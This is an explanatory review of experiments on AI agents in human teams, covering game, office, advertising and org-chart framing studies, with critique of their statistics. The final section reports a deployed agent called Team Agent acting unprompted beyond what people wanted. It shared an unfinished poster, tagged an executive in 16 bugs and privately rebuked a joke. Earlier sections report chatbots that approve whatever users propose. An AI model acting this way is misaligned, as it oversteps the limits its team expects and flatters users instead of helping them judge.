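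An escape-room experiment more directly varied how human an agent looked. Teams had three people, or two people and an artificial agent in the form of a box, an avatar or a very realistic humanoid. Conversations were more like those between people when the agent had a more humanlike body, but performance did not rise steadily with humanlikeness. Some teams with an agent did exceptionally well, and others did much worse than the all-human teams. The all-human teams were slower and made more errors, but they more often finished every task.

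Clever Lamarr most plausibly harmed the mountain-rescue teams by talking a lot while adding little. The harm from adding little fits Larson's finding that teams had worse experiences with an agent that organized them without working on the problem. But either trait could be enough to cause harm. A quiet agent that adds little may do no damage, while a talkative one with excellent ideas might still leave two students with little to say to each other. Separating the effects would take four versions of the agent, talkative or quiet, each with or without useful information.

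The studies of the hidden personas and Clever Lamarr can't show how long these effects last, because the agents spent only ten and eighteen minutes with each group, respectively. *Out of sync* followed student teams for five weeks, each working with one of two versions of an agent called Alex Ivy. The researchers suspected beforehand that people might accept a supportive version socially while giving it less credit for competence, and that the two judgments might diverge over the weeks. If so, a company that judged a friendly agent by its first meeting would see the warm welcome but miss the later loss of credibility.

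## Capable AI partners and the work teams produce

Clever Lamarr ran on a small model and added little to the rescue discussion. Whether a more capable agent improves a team's results seems to depend on the kind of work. True clues helped the puzzle teams, and a chatbot let one office worker do as well as a pair of colleagues, but a program that could beat almost every human player of a video game made teams play worse.

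### A skilled player joins the team

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, had 110 two-person teams play Dash and Dine, a game within *Super Mario Party*. In each one-minute round, players fetch a recipe's ingredients from a table. Two teams shared a screen as one "firm", so players had to work with their partner and avoid running into the other pair. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player, and the teams played six more. The AI was a real program, but it could not discuss plans with anyone.

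Kogut said in an interview, Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), that the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients in solo rounds and the human players 6.4. Only 3% of the people did better than the AI.

Teams in which an AI replaced a player collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved to about 4% for the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, teams with an AI collected about three fewer ingredients, roughly a quarter of one round's score. If individual skills simply added up, replacing an average player with the AI would have raised a team's score by about 9%, from 12.8 ingredients per round (2 × 6.4) to 13.9.

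By the last round, teams with an AI had caught up with the others, but judging by the solo scores, they should have been ahead. The solo scores may overstate the gain to expect, because the solo rounds came first and people had probably improved by the twelfth team round, while the program had not.

According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, players became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often after the AI arrived. The all-human teams that shared a screen with an AI also did worse in the first round after the change, and Kogut says their losses contributed equally to the drop in their firms' output. If some of these teams were among those that kept their members, the 8% figure understates the damage.

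### Trust, effort and the missing comparison

The researchers also found that the AI reduced individual effort and trust within the team. In surveys halfway through and at the end, 84% of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates. Kogut's explanation is that an AI makes a team less sociable, which lowers motivation, effort and trust.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who keep colliding with a partner have good reason to trust it less. Players could also have preferred human partners without being prejudiced, because the researchers paid bonuses for team performance and most teams did worse with the AI. Columbia Business School describes players as disliking the AI even when it earned them a larger bonus, but that can apply only to the teams whose scores rose.

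Any change of partner disrupts a pair that has played six rounds together, so the 8% drop may have little to do with AI. When the interviewer raised this objection, Kogut pointed to the losses among neighboring teams and said that the disruption spread to them only when the new partner was an AI. But this does not show whether a new human partner would have hurt the player's own team just as much.

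The researchers did plan for this comparison. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register randomized trials, appears to describe the same experiment. In its design, a third of the teams get an AI replacement, a third get a new human player and a third stay the same. An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* also mentions new human hires, but gives no figure for how their teams did.

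The registry entry also lists a condition in which some teams would have had an AI with weak "coordination ability", but the researchers dropped it before the experiment began. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a worse AI would have done more harm. High individual skill was still not enough to make the AI a useful partner at first.

Losses were largest among low- and medium-skilled teams, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients with an AI than before. Kogut therefore advises companies to pair AI with their most skilled workers first. That advice is based on only about twelve teams at each skill level, if a third of the 110 teams received the AI, as planned, and the researchers divided them into three levels.

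### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested AI on ordinary office work at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The journal version, published in June 2026, covers 791 professionals, 15 more than the working paper.

Each person spent a one-day online workshop between May and July 2024 working on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Every pair combined a commercial specialist with someone from research and development (R&D), as Procter & Gamble's own small innovation teams do. The company's business leaders would see the best proposals, so participants had a professional reason to try hard.

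People used the AI, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, through a chat window and decided what to do with its answers. Those working in pairs talked on a video call, and one of them shared a screen and submitted the result. The AI had no role of its own, so it was not a teammate in the sense of the puzzle or rescue experiments, despite the paper's title. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether good output helps people than of what happens when a machine joins their team.

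Experts who did not know how each solution had been produced rated its quality from 1 to 10. The table shows results in standard deviations above or below those of people who worked alone without AI. The last column instead shows the share of solutions in the top tenth.

| Who did the work | Solutions | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
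| One person | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 15.0% |

One person with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than a pair without it. The published standard errors imply an interval of about −0.09 to +0.35 for this gap, so the researchers' statement that the individual "matched" the pair is reasonable, though it may slightly understate the result.

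For a company that wants to add AI to an existing team, the relevant comparison is between pairs with and without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher on average quality, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.40, so AI may have helped pairs as much as it helped individuals, or not at all. Only people working alone showed a clear improvement in average quality with AI.

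When AI was available, adding a second person barely raised average quality (0.39 for pairs against 0.37 for individuals). Pairs with AI produced more of the very best solutions, about 19 of 126 compared with 12 of 155 for individuals with AI, though this difference was also not quite significant (p = 0.061). A company may therefore still want two people working together when it needs one excellent idea rather than many decent ones.

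People with AI also received an hour's training in using it, including a list of recommended prompts, so the study did not completely isolate the chatbot's effect. Their solutions were also much longer, at about 890 to 930 words compared with 380 for people working alone without AI, and evaluators may have given fuller proposals higher marks regardless of the central idea. Length cannot explain all of AI's benefit, because AI also raised the average quality of the five short ideas that participants listed before choosing one to develop.

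### Expertise and mood

AI helped both people who rarely developed new products and those who did so regularly. Among the occasional developers, individuals with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations above individuals without it, while pairs without AI scored only 0.02 above. Among the regular developers, the gains were 0.43 with AI and 0.31 with a colleague. The researchers conclude that AI can stand in for an experienced colleague. But the estimate for pairs of occasional developers is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.23, so they may also have benefited from working together.

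These results are in tension with Kogut's advice to start with the most skilled workers. In the video game, adding the AI hurt weaker players most. At Procter & Gamble, by contrast, people with less relevant experience could use the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge and take their time reading its answers.

AI also reduced differences between departments. Without it, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Solutions by pairs without AI clustered at the technical and commercial ends, which the researchers take as a sign that one member usually dominated. These clusters merged when pairs used AI.

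If that interpretation is right, a chatbot could ease a common source of conflict between departments. But the evidence for the two clusters is slight. The researchers measured clustering with a bimodality coefficient, which was 0.564 for pairs without AI and 0.482 for pairs with it. An even spread scores about 0.556, and higher scores suggest two clusters, so the pairs without AI barely passed the threshold. The researchers also inferred dominance from the finished solutions, but both members of a pair may have liked a technical proposal.

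People who used AI ended the task in a better mood. Before and after the work, the researchers asked participants how enthusiastic, energetic and excited they felt, and how anxious, frustrated and distressed. Positive emotions rose 0.37 standard deviations more in pairs with AI than in pairs without it, and judging by the published standard errors, this gap is probably not due to chance. Negative emotions fell in pairs with AI, but this result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as experience and earlier AI use.

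The researchers take this as a sign that AI can fill part of a human teammate's social role. A simpler explanation is that people enjoy work more when it goes well. Participants had also signed up for a program to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed. The researchers asked people about their own mood, not how close the pairs felt to each other, so the result does not contradict the brainstorming experiment in which cohesion was lower when an AI joined. An AI in a chat window may not affect a pair's relationship.

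### Better ideas, weaker judgment

People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still ended up with better ideas because their whole set was better.

The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have weakened people's judgment by approving whatever they proposed, whereas a human colleague would have raised objections. People may also find it harder to judge an idea they did not work out for themselves. Either would be a drawback of the agreeableness that made the supportive persona popular with raters in the hidden-persona experiment. The researchers did not test these explanations, and they note that participants may not have used AI for the choice at all.

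Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions, while others kept none. In an interview with the software company Dropbox, Dell'Acqua described the danger of "falling asleep at the wheel", when people paste in answers without checking them. But heavy reuse does not prove that people failed to check the answers, since they can test and revise an answer through many prompts before copying it.

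Although their work improved, people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%. A manager who asked staff whether AI had improved their work might therefore get a more negative answer than the experts' ratings justify.

### An advertising partner that edits the work

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral ran an experiment in which the AI was more like a member of the team. Participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The agent could see the shared workspace, and every ten seconds it chose whether to send a message, rewrite the text, select an image, generate a new one or wait. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human until afterwards, so the results don't include any effect of knowing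 this.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral compared human-AI pairs with all-human pairs, using 2,234 people and 11,024 advertisements. They report that teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker. The 1,258 people with an AI partner made 7,266 advertisements, or 5.8 each. The 493 all-human pairs made the other 3,758, or about 7.6 per pair and 3.9 per person. An all-human pair therefore still produced more than one person with an AI, but used twice as much human labor.

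Nobody worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 5.8 came from the AI's help. Some of the advantage may also have come from the submission rules, since both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with an AI could submit without asking.

Independent raters judged the advertisements' text 0.32 points better on a seven-point scale when one partner was an AI, and the images 0.14 points worse. They were about equally likely to say they would click on advertisements made with or without an AI partner, and the two kinds performed similarly when the researchers ran a sample on the social network X. Ju and Aral attribute the mixed ratings to the uneven abilities of AI, which in 2024 was better at writing advertising copy than at judging which pictures would appeal to people. Newer models may not have this weakness with images.

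People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits and left more of the writing to it. Those who delegated more had higher-rated text, but their advertisements were also more alike. That similarity might matter more to a company that wants twenty different proposals than to one running a single campaign.

All-human pairs that exchanged more social and emotional messages produced more. But among people working with an AI, those who sent more of these messages produced fewer and worse advertisements, while those who kept to the task produced more and better ones. People who recognized that their partner was an AI talked more about the task.

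Ju and Aral suggest that people who mistake an AI for a person waste effort on politeness and rapport that the AI does not need. If so, an agent that passes as human could lower output even if everyone likes it. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's conversation styles or their beliefs about whether their partner was human. Some people may have started chatting because they were losing interest in the advertisements, and they would have produced less with any partner.

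### Giving the AI a personality

A second paper by Ju and Aral, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), analyzes the same 1,258 people who worked with an AI, so it is not a separate experiment. Before the task, each person answered a ten-item questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The researchers instructed each AI agent to show a high or low level of each trait, chosen at random.

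Raters preferred text made with AI agents instructed to be extraverted (p < 0.05) and disliked text made with agents instructed to be conscientious (p < 0.01), regardless of who worked with the agents. The second result is strange because conscientious human colleagues are usually an asset. The conscientious agents wrote longer opening messages, which may have taken time away from the work, but the researchers did not test this.

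The instructions changed the agents' behavior only a little. Ju and Aral measured each trait by combining several features of the agents' messages, such as exclamation marks for extraversion and requests for permission for agreeableness. Agents with high and low levels of a trait differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on these measures. The hidden-persona experiment used much stronger instructions.

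Ju and Aral mainly wanted to know whether certain people work better with certain kinds of agent. The table lists the significant results. Each result compares the effect of a high level of an AI trait on people who scored high on a particular trait of their own with its effect on people who scored low.

| Person's trait | AI's trait that went with better advertisements | AI's trait that went with worse advertisements |
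|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Extraverted (text) | Conscientious (text, images, likelihood of clicking) |
| Conscientious | Conscientious, open (text and images) | Agreeable (text) |
| Open | Conscientious (text) | Agreeable (text) |
| Agreeable | – | Extraverted (text), open (images) |
| Neurotic | – | Conscientious (likelihood of clicking) |

The results in the table follow no simple rule. Matching personalities seemed to help extraverts and conscientious people, but an agreeable agent had no detectable effect for agreeable people. A company could not have predicted these pairings from theories of human teams, and Ju and Aral say they were not fully predictable in advance.

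The three largest effects were harmful. On a combined score for text, image and likelihood of clicking, extraverts with a conscientious AI scored 0.39 standard deviations lower, conscientious people with an agreeable AI 0.29 lower, and neurotic people with a conscientious AI 0.26 lower. The researchers had a language model label the chats from these pairings. According to its labels, the agents questioned their human partners slightly less and took direction slightly more than agents with low levels of the same trait. Like the chatbot at Procter & Gamble, they may have objected too rarely.

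The sizes of these effects are easy to misread. The researchers put each human trait on a scale from 0 to 1, and the coefficient compares people at its two ends:

pairing effect = (high-trait AI − low-trait AI, for people scoring 1) − (high-trait AI − low-trait AI, for people scoring 0)

Few people are at either end of the extraversion scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the effect of pairing with a conscientious AI would differ by 0.39 × 0.25, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The abstract describes advertisements by extraverts with a conscientious AI as the lowest in quality, but the coefficient shows only that a conscientious AI suited extraverts less than it suited introverts.

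The pairing of human and AI traits had no clear effect on how people felt about the teamwork. After the task, people completed a 35-item questionnaire on communication, coordination, balance of contributions, mutual support, effort and cohesion. None of the 25 combinations of human and AI traits had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The largest estimate for the social side of teamwork was about 0.20 standard deviations, an effect the researchers think their sample was too small to detect reliably. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork on all six measures. In this experiment, people's own personalities predicted the cohesion they reported much better than the AI's personality did.

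### From ratings to clicks

Ju and Aral then tested 1,152 of the advertisements made with an AI by running them on X in January and February 2025. Advertisements whose text raters had scored one standard deviation higher received 7.0% more clicks per view, and those whose images scored one standard deviation higher cost 3.9%, or $0.30, less per click. Customers therefore seemed to respond to some of the same qualities as the raters.

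The field results do not directly show that the right personality increases clicks. The researchers multiply the largest pairing effect by the effect of text quality (0.39 × 7.0%) to estimate a gain of about 2.7% in the click rate. They treat a difference in the combined score as a difference in text quality alone, and they compare people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the same calculation gives about 0.7%. If one in a hundred viewers normally clicks, that is seven more clicks per 100,000 views.

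Such a gain could still be worthwhile for a large advertiser, because changing one line of instructions takes little effort. But a company would have to find the right line for its own model and task, since these results come from one version of GPT-4o, one kind of work and a single session. Comparing people assigned to agents according to the table with people assigned at random would show whether the pairings work.

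### Predicting a partner and dividing the work

The video game and the written work may place different demands on partners, which would explain the losses in one and the gains in the other. In Dash and Dine, a player has a fraction of a second to guess where a partner will run next and choose a different path. A wrong guess causes a collision that nobody can undo. After six rounds, players knew something about their partner's habits, but that knowledge became useless when the AI arrived.

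When people produce written work with an AI, they do not need to predict what it will do, because they can read its paragraph and then change it, ask for another or throw it away. If they notice that a suggestion is bad, they lose only the time spent reading it. They can also divide the work, for example by leaving the wording to the AI and choosing the pictures themselves.

A simple way to express the difference is

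team output = what the members could produce separately − what they lose through poor coordination

Judging by the solo scores, a team with an average player and the AI could produce 13.9 ingredients per round. Such teams probably produced about 11.8 (92% of 12.8) in the first round after the change. Poor coordination and lower effort would therefore have reduced their output by roughly 2.1 ingredients, about twice the 1.1 that the AI's greater skill should have added. Poor coordination probably does much less harm in written work, so more of the AI's ability reaches the final product.

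*Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a University of Newcastle experiment that supports this account. Teams played a game similar to Pong. Although the researchers matched the AI's skill to that of the human players, all-human teams did better, apparently because people were better at understanding their partners and adjusting to them.

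The experiments also differ in whether the AI replaced a human partner. In the video game, it replaced a partner the player already knew, while at Procter & Gamble it replaced nobody. The advertising task suggests that replacement is not the whole explanation, because there the AI took the place of a human partner and people still produced more and better text. But those participants had never worked with anyone else, so they lost no established partner. The brainstorming pairs were more like the game players, because they already knew each other before the AI was introduced.

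People's beliefs about their partner may also matter. The game players knew that their partner was a program, while the advertising participants had to guess. In the spacecraft task, which also required constant adjustment to a partner, merely believing that a teammate was an AI was associated with lower scores. Some of the 8% loss in the video game could therefore come from knowing that the partner was a program rather than from the way it moved.

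An agent's job title does not determine which kind of work it will do. A customer service agent that drafts replies for a colleague to approve does work that people can divide, and its colleagues can judge each draft on its merits. An agent that speaks during a live call with the customer has to anticipate when its colleague will speak and what they will say, and it may talk over them even if its answers are good.

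## AI presented as a colleague or as a tool

An agent's job title can still change how people treat its work. Some companies now give their agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organizational chart. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, learned of the practice in October 2025, when two human resources executives said at a conference that treating agents like real employees raised productivity (*We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, The Star, 2026). With researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Wiles then tested how the title affects the managers who check an agent's work.

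Calling an AI an "employee" or a "tool" differs from the identity label in earlier experiments, because everyone knows in both cases that it is an AI and only its place in the organization changes.

### Reviewing documents by ALEX-3

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance at private companies. Of these managers, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

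The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three introductions. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the documents were drafted by ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The third read that they were drafted by Alex, a human employee who also reported to them.

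The main measure of accuracy, F1, combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall, the share of all errors that the manager found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a manager reviews documents with ten errors and flags five passages, four of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53.

Managers also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Almost everyone asked when nothing was at stake, so the researchers tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their organization's leaders, the AI system and others.

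The table shows how the "AI employee" title changed these outcomes compared with the "AI tool" title. All numbers are percentage points, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average with "AI tool", companies with AI on the chart | Effect, all managers | Effect, companies without AI on the chart | Effect, companies with AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 44 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
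| Errors found (recall) | 37 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for another review at a stake | 50 | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, the AI's title had no significant effect on any main outcome. It made a difference only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organizational chart.

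### What the published percentages refer to

The experiment became widely known through a *Harvard Business Review* article by the same researchers and a fifth author. BCG's summary of that article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an "employee", and refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that managers were 44% more likely to pass questionable work on for further review. Neither account mentions that the working paper found such effects in only one group of companies. If managers from those companies were as likely as others to finish the experiment, they numbered about 190, or just over 60 for each way of introducing the AI.

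The figures also mix relative and absolute changes. The 44% is a relative increase in the share of managers asking for another review, from 50% to 72%. The drop in personal responsibility is given as 9 points, from 51 to about 42, which is a relative drop of 18%. The working paper does not report the 18% drop in errors found. It reports a 16% fall in F1, and the table shows a drop in recall of about 19%, so the published 18% probably describes much the same result.

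Some reported effects did not come from the experiment. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them. But Wiles and colleagues found that the "employee" title had no effect on worries about job security. Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, which summarizes the magazine article, describes the 7% as a difference between companies that did and didn't already present AI as a teammate. Those companies differ in many other ways, such as how much they use AI.

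### How far to believe the result

Wiles and colleagues expected the "AI employee" title to have a larger effect in companies that put AI on the organizational chart, because they think this makes the title more credible. The evidence for this difference is strongest for requests for another review (p of about 0.004) and weaker for accuracy (about 0.03). For responsibility, the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (0.06 for the manager's own share and 0.07 for the AI's).

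Researchers who find no overall effect can often find one in some subgroup by chance. The public part of the preregistration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes but no comparison between companies with and without AI on their charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The researchers also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. The result for requests would remain significant after a strict correction for four splits, but the result for accuracy would not.

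The shift in responsibility also appeared in companies without AI on their organizational charts. In companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, managers assigned about 5.5 more points of responsibility to an AI employee than to an AI tool (p < 0.01). This suggests that calling AI an employee can by itself shift some of the blame to it.

The introductions also differed in how long the drafter had been in use. The managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so they may have checked the tool's work more carefully because it was new. The human Alex had also been there for six months, though, and managers did not check that work less than the tool's, which counts somewhat against this explanation. About a quarter of the managers in the "tool" and "human" groups later misreported who had drafted the documents, compared with about a tenth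 in the "AI employee" group. That confusion probably made the measured effects smaller.

### How less checking affects the finished work

ALEX-3's documents were no worse than the AI tool's, because they were the same documents. The final version can still be worse, since it contains every error that the reviewers miss:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share the manager finds) × (1 − share of drafts reviewed again × share the second reviewer finds)

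At a company that lists AI agents on its org chart, a manager reviewing a draft with 100 errors would find 37 if the AI is presented as a tool and 30 if it is presented as an employee. If nobody else checks the draft, 70 errors reach the customer instead of 63, an increase of 11%.

A second reviewer may make up for this. Suppose second reviewers find 40% of the remaining errors. If half the drafts get another review with an AI tool and 72% do with an AI employee, about 50 errors remain on average in both cases, but colleagues do 22 more reviews per 100 drafts with the employee. Errors that one person overlooked are probably harder to find, though. If second reviewers find only 20% of them, about 57 errors remain with the tool and 60 with the employee, and the company also pays for the extra reviews.

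Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers who ask for another review are "passing the buck" and making work for others. The experiment's results are more favorable to asking. In companies with AI on their organizational charts, the AI employee title made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly between asking for help and finishing alone, where the correct choice was to ask if they had found fewer than half of the errors. They checked badly, but many of them asked for the help they needed. A team may lose little quality this way if it has enough reviewers, but otherwise it would have to catch the errors itself.

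### Whose mistake it is

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares giving an AI agent a job title to naming a spreadsheet. Someone who makes a mistake with a spreadsheet normally blames themselves, but if the spreadsheet is called Steve, Wiles says, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass reports that one manager described this happening with an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

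This could reduce friction between people, since nobody has to accuse a colleague. But a company can't meaningfully discipline or dismiss Kevin, so there may be no one accountable for the mistake, and the people involved may disagree about who should be. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that in morally sensitive decisions, such as lending or hiring, human employees may get more than their share of the blame when they work with AI. A manager who feels less responsible for an AI employee's work could therefore have a boss who thinks the manager is fully responsible, a likely source of process conflict.

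Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies pair each agent with a person who answers for its work, and that they set minimum standards for reviews. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises companies to treat agents more like employees, but also wants explicit accountability and human responsibility for oversight, so the two disagree mainly about what to call the agents. The experiment did not test whether naming a responsible person when introducing the agent would restore careful checking.

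The title's one benefit was that it raised the share of all managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%. It did not make them more interested in adopting AI, which Kropp and colleagues say is the benefit many leaders hope for.

### Feeling like a team with the AI

If people accept an AI more readily when it seems like a colleague, they might also feel closer to it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tested this online in *Working With AI*. They kept 217 of the 484 people they recruited, of whom about 150 read about an AI and the rest about a human assistant. The AI group imagined a working day in recruitment or science with an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate, then rated how much they saw it as each, how much they trusted it and how cohesive they felt with it.

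People who saw the AI as a teammate reported much more cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. The obvious advice to companies is to present AI as a teammate, but the experiment does not support it, because the text hardly changed how people saw the AI:

| Rating | Text presented a tool | Text presented a teammate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a teammate (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.68 | 0.298 |
| AI as a tool (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.48 | 0.162 |
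| From tool (1) to teammate (100) | 27.67 | 30.60 | 0.416 |

Most participants saw the AI as a tool whichever text they read. Differences in how they saw it therefore came almost entirely from their own experience of AI and opinions about it. Someone who likes AI may call it a teammate and also report a good relationship with it, without either answer causing the other. The text had no significant direct effect on cohesion either. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and their hypotheses exploratory, but they still advise organizations that seeing AI as a teammate helps.

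The two ratings may also measure nearly the same thing. One item on the teammate scale is "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one on the cohesion scale is "I have a good relationship with the AI". After a standard adjustment for the unreliability of questionnaires, the correlation between the two ratings rises to about 0.9. The researchers say the difference between the two ideas is unclear.

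The cohesion scale measures only the bond between the participant and the AI, not the bond between the people on a team, which seemed to weaken when an AI joined pairs who already knew each other.

*Cracking the Case Together* (2026), a study of people solving mysteries with an AI, reports a similar result from actual conversations. Participants who perceived the AI as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion, and their conversations were more collaborative and positive. This is better evidence than an imagined working day, but the study again compares people by how they saw the AI, so a pleasant conversation may have made the AI seem like a teammate rather than the reverse.

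*What's in a Name* (2026) offers a more detailed theory of why titles matter, based on the kind of mind people see in a machine. It examines how presenting AI as a teammate, support or tool shapes acceptance through perceived agency, the ability to plan and act, and perceived conscious experience, such as the ability to feel. Its three studies are a survey of employees who use AI at least weekly and two experiments with written scenarios. The distinction could help explain the managers' behavior. People can plausibly blame an agent that seems able to plan and act even if they don't believe it has feelings, whereas closeness probably depends more on the agent seeming to feel something. If so, calling AI a teammate might lead employees to check its work less without making them feel much closer to it. Surveys and written scenarios cannot test this fully.

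### An agent that speaks up unasked

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, a real AI agent deployed in existing teams. It ran for five months in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at a large technology company, evidently Google, where all the researchers work. It had its own account, and its developers told it to be friendly and sociable. People could call on it, but it could also act unprompted, for example by proposing a meeting or filing a bug after reading a chat.

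The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. They deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The interviewers did not help develop the agent, but some of the paper's co-authors did.

One breakdown occurred because colleagues know which files are current and which are old drafts, but nobody writes this down. Team Agent treated every file as equally up to date and marked differences between versions as errors. Developers arrived one morning to find notifications about a large number of comments, and one participant said that checking them "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it inferred that an executive who was in the team also fixed bugs.

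Another problem concerned information that people could access but had no permission to share. A participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was coming along well. Team Agent promptly posted the link. A human colleague with the same access would probably have understood that the poster wasn't ready. To protect privacy, the developers had prevented the agent from using private conversations in group chats. Some participants found this made it less useful, because a good program manager uses things learned in private without repeating them.

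The agent also misjudged the tone of conversations. When colleagues were happily debating an idea, it interrupted to suggest a meeting, mistaking useful task conflict for a problem. One participant pointed out that this creates a social obligation, because someone then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted. In another team, the agent privately criticized a sarcastic joke it had taken seriously. One person said they felt a "need to be super positive all the time" in case it complained again.

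Such interventions may weaken the bonds between people even if nobody quarrels with the agent. Some participants moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent, and one suspected the team was using its shared chat less. Another said colleagues no longer answered requests for help after the agent had reacted to them, "because they assume someone is handling it". These are impressions, and the researchers did not measure changes in how people communicated. Researchers could use the company's chat logs to check whether people wrote or replied to each other less.

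Some people liked the same behavior that annoyed others. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent politely asked two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread, and a participant thought it handled this very nicely. When an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking, it sent him or her a private message asking for such feedback to come in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." Others found the agent's praise and emojis fake or unsettling. Reactions to a humanlike manner seem to depend on the audience more than a company can easily predict, so a single friendly persona for every team is a poor choice.

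Participants did not always trust Team Agent despite its technical skill. It found at least one bug in a way that a participant thought no human would have tried, but it could also "get all the social norms wrong". People usually judge a colleague's competence from a few examples, which is unreliable for an agent that is excellent at one task and hopeless at another. One participant began ignoring the agent early on after learning "not to trust it". A correct comment at the wrong moment may therefore damage an agent's credibility much as a wrong answer does, although most experiments on output quality test only wrong answers.

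Qadri and colleagues propose that teams start an agent with few powers and let it act unprompted only once it has proved reliable. Some teams had already done this, treating the agent like a new hire and giving it low-stakes tasks where they could correct its mistakes. A participant who felt the company had "thrust" the agent on the team said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". The researchers also recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent and how sociable it should be. They want a code of conduct for agents, clear responsibility for their actions, and software that marks an agent's changes and lets people undo them.

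These remedies are sensible, but the researchers did not test them, and the agent's safeguards show how such measures can fail. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on a list that the team had approved, yet one participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to receive them. A team administrator may have set up the list without explaining it, so the formal consent rule did not make people feel they had consented.

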